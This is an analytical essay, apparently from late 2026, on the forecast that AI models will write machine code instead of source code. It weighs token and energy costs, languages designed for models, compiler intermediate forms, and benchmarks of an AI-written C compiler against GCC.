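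GCC compiles the source code of SQLite, a database program, into a 1.40 MB binary in about seven and a half minutes. At 2.4 tokens per byte, a model would have to write about 3.4 million tokens to produce the same file. At the price engrlog gives for Claude Opus 4.6, $25 per million output tokens, one attempt without corrections would cost $84.

This comparison is unfair to Musk, though, because somebody also has to write the source code. If a model writes it, we should compare the tokens for the source with the tokens for the binary. The array function `total` has 42 tokens in C, and its 19 bytes of machine code would take about 46. The difference can be much larger after optimisation, as it was for the contest programs that Wei and colleagues compiled. No study here has measured this difference for whole applications.

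Length also matters because every extra instruction is another chance to make a mistake, as the earlier calculation for assembly showed. engrlog's further claim that a language model cannot produce a correct binary at all is too strong, at least for changes to small programs, as GPT-6.1 Sol's edits later in the year showed.

Musk also endorsed a post that called direct generation the most energy-efficient approach to computing, according to engrlog. At 4 joules per token, a figure for the older model Llama 65B, writing the SQLite binary would take about 3.7 kilowatt-hours, far more than a compiler needs. But if the new binary saved one watt on each of a thousand servers, it would save that much energy in under four hours. The energy argument therefore depends on whether the model's binary is faster than the compiler's.

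### Repairing a program without its source

When a compiled program crashes, its developers can usually find the line of source code responsible, and version control shows them who changed that line and when. If the binary is all they have, they start from a memory address. Supporters of the forecast can answer that models are getting good at working from binaries, as GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench show, although Astra had a decompiler.

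A decompiler can't recover information that was never in the binary, such as the reason for a limit or a rule about which inputs are allowed. In a discussion under a second essay, published on blog.ploeh.dk in July 2026, Seemann argues that even models will need to record such conditions somewhere, because no general-purpose language can express all of them. Today programmers put them in comments. Seemann asks why developers wouldn't keep the source code if they have to store this information next to the binary anyway.

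Seemann's essay is about whether code quality will matter once only models work with code. He imagines a language made for models, which he calls LLaMe, and suspects that programs in it could still become slow and expensive to change. Even machine code involves choices, such as whether to reuse a register or use a different one. Human advice about short functions and descriptive names might not help a model, which would have to learn from its own experience. Seemann calls most of this speculation and acknowledges that the problem may never arise.

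### Stopping at the compiler's intermediate form

Some proposals would remove source code but keep part of the compiler. Stephen Cass, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, has suggested that models could go straight from a prompt to an intermediate language. According to Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve*, Cass thinks models should not go as far as machine code, because a compiler is still needed to handle different processors. Programmers would choose the interfaces and algorithms, test the program in separate parts, and change the prompt instead of the code.

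A compiler's IR would suit this plan in some ways. The back end would still choose the registers and work out the jump distances, and most of the program would remain portable. Training data wouldn't be a problem either, because anyone can produce IR by compiling ordinary source code, although *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) notes that developers have put little emphasis on training models directly on it.

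The disadvantage of IR is that it contains little information about what a program is for. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) compares several intermediate forms that a model could use when rewriting existing software, including pseudocode, a graph and a compiler-style IR. A description in plain language worked best. This suggests that models work better with forms that state the program's purpose, though it doesn't show that they would write new programs badly in IR. IR also lacks most of what Seemann values in a language with strict types, and it is unclear what writing IR would gain over compiling a few lines of C.

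### Languages designed for models

Seemann would prefer the opposite, a new language with as many automatic checks as possible, even if people found it tedious to write. Several developers have tried this. Alasdair Allan's language Vera requires code to specify what must be true before and after each function runs, and refers to values by type and position instead of by name. Vera is newer than the models tested on it, so they had to learn it from one document in the prompt. The table shows the share of programs that gave the right output in Allan's *VeraBench* (2026).

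| Model | Python | TypeScript | Vera | Vera minus Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 91% | 100% | +14 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 79% | 83% | −5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% | 88% | −8 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 83% | 78% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 88% | 79% | −17 |

Allan concludes that the design of a language seems to matter more than the amount of training data. The table doesn't support this well, because five of the six models did better in Python. Each model also ran only once on 50 problems, and in an earlier version of the benchmark, Sonnet 4 scored higher in Vera than in TypeScript. In these runs, the prompt supplied the formal conditions for each function. When GPT-4.1 had to work them out from a description, its score in Vera fell from 91% to 50%.

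Still, an average of about 87% is high for a language that the models had never seen, and far above what stronger models achieved in Cangjie without help. *Anka* (2025) reports a similar result for a small data-processing language. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, learned it from the prompt, and 99.9% of its programs were syntactically valid, though a valid program can still do the wrong thing. The two results suggest that a new language needn't be a serious handicap if it is small and the prompt explains it well.

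Other languages aim to save tokens. The documentation for ilo, Docs.rs' *ilo* (2026), has as its example a function that multiplies a price by a quantity and adds tax. ilo puts operators first, so `s=*p q` stores the price times the quantity, and the whole function fits on one line. The documentation claims that this line has 10 tokens and 20 characters, compared with 30 tokens in Python. But the line has 36 characters. If we count every name and symbol separately, as for the array function, it has 28 tokens and the Python version has 24. A model's tokenizer may combine some of the symbols, but it is unlikely to get the number down to 10. (The ilo version does include types, which the Python version leaves out.)

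*Token Sugar* (2025) describes a more cautious method. A specially trained model writes common patterns in a shorthand, and a program turns the shorthand back into the original source code by fixed rules, so developers keep ordinary source code and all its tools. In the paper's example, the shorthand shortens the code from 40 tokens to 23, as counted by GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Shorter programs may not save many tokens. Wu and colleagues found that the extra tokens open models used in OCaml came almost entirely from the work around the program, not from its length. A compact language that causes a few more mistakes could therefore require more tokens than Python.

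Vercel Labs, part of a web-hosting company, released the best-known of these languages, Zero, in May 2026. Its compiler's messages are meant to be read mainly by agents, not people. Vercel promotes Zero as faster, smaller and easier for agents to repair. By August it had more than 5,200 stars on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026), though stars measure interest, not how well agents program in the language. According to an article summarised on Slashdot, Andrea Griffiths of GitHub said that no language made for AI had yet found meaningful adoption.

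### A processor designed for models

*An AI writes the machine code*, on the website llmtobinary, comes closest to what Musk described. A visitor describes a program, and a model writes its bytes for ANMA-1, a processor designed for AI to program. There is no source code and no compiler. The site doesn't give a success rate or compare the programs with compiled ones, so it shows only that the idea can work in a demonstration.

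ANMA-1 also exists only as a simulation in the browser, so software on an ordinary computer has to carry out its instructions, as an interpreter does for Python. In that respect, its bytes are more like a compact intermediate language than machine code for a real chip. A designer could make such a processor easier for models to use, for instance by giving every instruction the same length and letting jumps refer to their targets by name. But as the processor takes over more of this bookkeeping, it does more of an assembler's job.

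### Claude's C compiler as a test

Costa argues that if AI became better than compilers at producing machine code, it would write a better compiler and use that from then on. Anthropic's experiment with a C compiler in February 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this. The agents wrote the compiler in Rust because Carlini asked them to, so the project doesn't show which language they would have chosen. They produced 140 million tokens of output while building the compiler, which could then translate any number of C programs without using any more.

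Lattner describes the compiler the agents wrote as a competent textbook implementation with a design much like LLVM's, and sees nothing novel in it. He adds that the code of LLVM and GCC was clearly in Claude's training data.

Programs compiled with CCC also run much slower than those compiled with GCC. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compared the two compilers using SQLite and a small test program with 32 variables.

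| | GCC, unoptimised | GCC, optimised (`-O2`) | Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of SQLite | 1.55 MB | 1.40 MB | 4.27 MB |
| 42 database operations | 10.3 s | 6.1 s | 2 h 6 min |
| Small test program | 2.0 s | 0.2 s | 8.6 s |

SQLite gave correct results with both compilers, but it took 737 times as long to run when built with Claude's compiler as with unoptimised GCC. A single query accounted for nearly all of that time, taking 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without that query, the slowdown is around tenfold.

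The version of SQLite built with Claude's compiler probably did far more work for the same answer, perhaps because the compiler had mistranslated a part of SQLite that normally avoids a slow search. The engineer instead blames the compiler's habit of moving values between registers and memory, and says the delay builds up over a billion steps. That can't explain the slowdown, because if every step takes four times as long, a billion steps also take four times as long. GCC's version also can't have performed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. The small test program is a better guide to the ordinary quality of the compiler's code. It took about four times as long to run as the unoptimised GCC version and 42 times as long as the optimised one.

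Dinesh Kumar Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports a smaller gap in another test. A program that simulates a simple computer took 2.76 times as long to run when compiled with Claude's compiler as it did when compiled by GCC with optimisation on, but it ran 12% faster than when compiled by GCC with optimisation off. The size of the gap depends on the program, but Claude's compiler did not beat GCC with optimisation on in either test.

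The agents had the most trouble with the last steps before the finished binary. Carlini writes that their assembler and linker, which turn assembly into bytes and join the pieces into one file, were still somewhat buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration. In the harshanu.space test, Claude's compiler translated all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel without an error, but linking them failed with about 40,800 errors, most of them caused by faulty tables that record where things are in the program. A model that wrote binaries directly would have to do the work of these steps correctly without a linker to report errors.

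The experiment tests only part of the forecast. The agents wrote general rules for translating C, so they couldn't make use of what a particular program is for, which is a model's main advantage over a compiler. The model that Wei and colleagues trained beat GCC, but only when it started from GCC's output. Opus 4.6 is also old by December 2026, and a newer model might write a much better compiler. By Costa's argument, that would make direct binaries less useful, since everyone could compile their source code with that compiler.

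### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

With less than a month of the year left, the forecast has not come true. Agents have taken over a large share of programming, but they write source code in established languages such as TypeScript, Python and Rust.

Musk's own companies also work with source code. In July 2026, xAI published its coding agent, Grok Build, which is about 844,530 lines of Rust, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. In August, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, as Pearl (2026) reports in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. Cursor makes an editor for source code, so SpaceX would have had little reason to pay that much for it if it had expected source code to disappear within months.

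The forecast was less wrong about what models can do. GPT-6.1 Sol's edits show that a 2026 model can write small amounts of working machine code without tools. Nobody has published a careful measurement of how long a program the newest models could write this way, and the limit may well rise quickly. But a higher limit would not by itself give people a reason to give up source code, because a model that good at machine code could also write excellent source code, which a compiler would translate with very little computation.

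Writing machine code directly makes more sense where no compiler does the job well. The owner of an old program may have lost its source code and need one change. A new chip may have no good compiler yet, or a routine may run so often that saving a few instructions is worth days of work. In Carlini's project, for example, the agents' compiler couldn't make the code that starts an x86 computer small enough. A model that could write those few kilobytes of machine code directly would have been useful there.
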